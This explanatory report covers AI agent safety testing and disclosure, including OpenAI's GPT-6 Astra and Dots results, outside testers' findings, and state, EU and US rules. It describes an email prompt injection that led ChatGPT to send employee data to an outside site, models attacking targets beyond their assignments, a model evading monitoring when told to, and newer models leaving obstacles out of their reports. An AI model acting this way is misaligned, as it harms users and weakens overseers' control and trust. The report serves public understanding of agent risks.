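Prompt-injection attacks on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026, seldom worked when typed directly into the chat but succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Even rare failures become numerous when many people use an agent. In a hypothetical case where 10 million people each gave an agent one task a day, and it made an unauthorised purchase once in 100,000 tasks, there would be 100 such purchases every day. A developer therefore has to test an agent many thousands of times before it can rely on a low measured failure rate.

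### Two documented failures

In 2025 outside security researchers showed OpenAI how a single email could hijack ChatGPT. The email looked like routine staff paperwork. It claimed that the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and told it to submit an employee's name and address to an outside website. OpenAI reported that the attack worked half the time in testing when a user made an ordinary request for ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees. The attack was a demonstration and had no known victims.

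AI systems also went beyond their assignments without an attacker's involvement, attacking real outside targets during cybersecurity tests in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). One incident involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it then imposed strict controls on training and testing. It says it later began monitoring all internal tool use by its most capable models, with alerts to staff who can stop the work.

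These experiments by developers and testers show that a model can go beyond its task without being told to. Because they were experiments, they don't measure how often a shopping assistant will misbehave.

### Testing the agent as well as the model

A test of a model alone can miss risks that depend on which tools it has, what it must ask permission for and how long it runs. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The latest edition (Staufer and colleagues, February 2026) covered six areas: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. It found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of 30 products.

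Dots and Muse came out after that edition, so it can't show whether developers have since improved their disclosure. OpenAI has done so for at least one product, Dots. The company publishes system cards, which report how it tested a model and what risks it found. On the day it launched Dots, it added an appendix about the agent to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs Dots.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and Dots

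The main part of the card describes tests in imitation workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing on purpose, though every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The figures are the share of tests with a bad outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
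|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The newer model did much better. The confirmation policy more than halved the older model's failures but made little difference to the newer model's and did not reduce its data leaks. An agent that doesn't recognise a disclosure as sensitive won't request confirmation. The rates come from tests designed to provoke failures, so they should be far higher than in ordinary use.

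For Dots, OpenAI focused on what happens when an agent runs for a long time. In one evaluation, testers changed the conditions partway through a task, for instance by withdrawing permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the tester explicitly changed a permission.

In another test, Dots had to complete a series of related tasks and infer the different limits on each from business records and context. It overstepped these limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI rated all of these violations as moderate. They included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document. The result suggests that an agent used for months may blur the boundaries between jobs in a way that a short test would miss.

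OpenAI also had an automated attacker send malicious emails to Dots. No attack succeeded in 100 runs, each with 166 attacks among 500 emails. The attacker also failed in all 2,638 attempts in which it kept rewriting an email in response to earlier failures.

Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. A bigger weakness of the test is that OpenAI used a version of the same attacking system, GPT-Red, to train GPT-6 Astra to resist attacks. The model may therefore resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks from other sources.

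Outside testing gives some reason to think so. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on the model in coding, browsing and other tool-based tasks. Attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested the model with its safeguards, not Dots itself, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

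OpenAI discloses some unflattering findings too. People it asked to attack Dots found weaknesses in how the agent handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and says this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It admits it is still working on known vulnerabilities, but considers the launch justified because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either unusually permissive instructions or advanced techniques. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade internal monitoring when testers tell it to try.

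### Where outside testers disagreed

OpenAI based one test on the kind of problem that had led to the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard cybersecurity exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to take the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, got a less reassuring result in its own simulations, where GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its assignment more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. Both the Institute and OpenAI ran their tests without the filters that normally block such activity, so the difference in results probably comes from the scenarios. OpenAI cautions that its result covers two planted services and does not show that the model would respect every boundary.

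A reader who saw only the developer's test might have concluded that the problem was solved. The Institute could publish a different finding because it had access to the model before release.

OpenAI released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. According to the company's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agent work but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This matters because users often have only the agent's report to go on when deciding whether to let it continue. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

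### Comparing developers

Anthropic has also published outside test results for models with tools. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reported that a single prompt injection from a Gray Swan benchmark worked about one time in 20. When an attacker made ten attempts, at least one worked about a third of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse on the same test. All of these models are now old, and the figures can't be compared with the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra because the attacks were different. But testing the three companies' models on the same benchmark was more useful to customers than each company reporting its own tests.

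Google published its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, its equivalent of a system card, the same month, along with a longer report on severe risks such as cyberattacks. It described the protections for its browser agent in the separate security post. Anyone choosing an agent therefore had to piece together different kinds of documents from different companies. A shared set of tests, with an outside tester making the same number of attempts on each product, would help more than longer system cards.

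### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even a good report is of little use if it arrives after people have started using the product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days offered it to free users. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reports that Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, called the release "experimental" and said Google had already done safety testing and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

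Google published a short model card on 16 April, three weeks after it released the model. In August, 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking its promise, made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, to be open about its safety testing, TIME reported. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

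A company can reasonably delay a full report on a small trial. The case for delay is weak once anyone can use the model, because labelling it "experimental" does not protect users. Google's practice had improved by that November, when it published the Gemini 3 Pro model card with the model.

OpenAI had a similar lapse with its Atlas browser agent, launched in October 2025. It mostly referred readers with questions about prompt injection to the card for ChatGPT agent, a product from July, whereas Dots had its own appendix from the first day. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained about the lack of detail on Atlas, and OpenAI's head of information security posted a fuller explanation soon after the launch.

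### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved in those assessments. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

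An agent that empties one person's bank account falls far below that threshold. The duty to report also applies to models rather than products, so a developer that connects an already released model to email and a payment system may not have to publish anything new. OpenAI's appendix on Dots probably went beyond what California required.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to the California law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

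Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, including by considering a model's access to tools when assessing its risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act.

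Under the code, developers send the full report on a model to the Commission's AI Office, while the public, including customers, may get only a summary. Ortiz attributes the late arrival of Dots in the EU, Britain and Switzerland to the extra time needed for regulatory approvals, but does not say what regulators asked about.

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. Developers may therefore feel they have little choice but to take part. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing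 to release information about the framework.

| Rule | Does it cover agents? | Who checks? | Is military use exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Through the underlying model, for catastrophic risks | The attorney general can sue, but the law requires no independent audit | Largely, because lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | The new state office and the attorney general | Probably much as in California |
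| EU AI Act and code | Through the underlying model, including its access to tools | The AI Office, which can demand information and test models | Yes, for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| US voluntary framework | Not publicly known | The federal government | Not publicly known |

The European exemption covers military models only if they are "exclusively" for that purpose. The Act still applies to a model that a developer sells to both the public and an army, but not to a version that only the army uses. California's law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a Pentagon contract that required secrecy could override the state's disclosure requirement.

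### What disclosure can and cannot fix

Disclosure is most useful when somebody can still act on it. SecureBio, a research group that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version, tested without its outer filters, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological security checks. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public may never have been in danger, but the fix restored a second layer of protection. The fix came from private access before release, and publishing the report afterwards let others learn that the check had worked.

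Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards for Dots, because the full version contains information that could help attackers. The exact wording of an email that defeats an agent, or the score at which a filter blocks a message, would be useful to an attacker. Failure rates, the number of attempts and a general description of unsolved weaknesses would be much less useful. California's law sensibly allows a developer to black out trade secrets and security details, but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years.

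Publishing test results does little good when the tests are too easy or readers can't act on the results. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because its recent models nearly always passed them, which was better than continuing to report near-perfect scores. An individual who sees a bad result can cancel a subscription or disconnect an email account. An employee whose company has enabled an agent for everyone may not have that choice, and a person whose details are in someone else's inbox does not.

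Pentagon staff use models from the same companies, but a system card about shopping and office email offers little guidance on how a model will behave with a military database. People can read system cards without a lawsuit, which was needed to get the Pentagon contracts. But none of the four rules clearly requires a developer to publish how its model performs when a soldier connects it to a list of targets.
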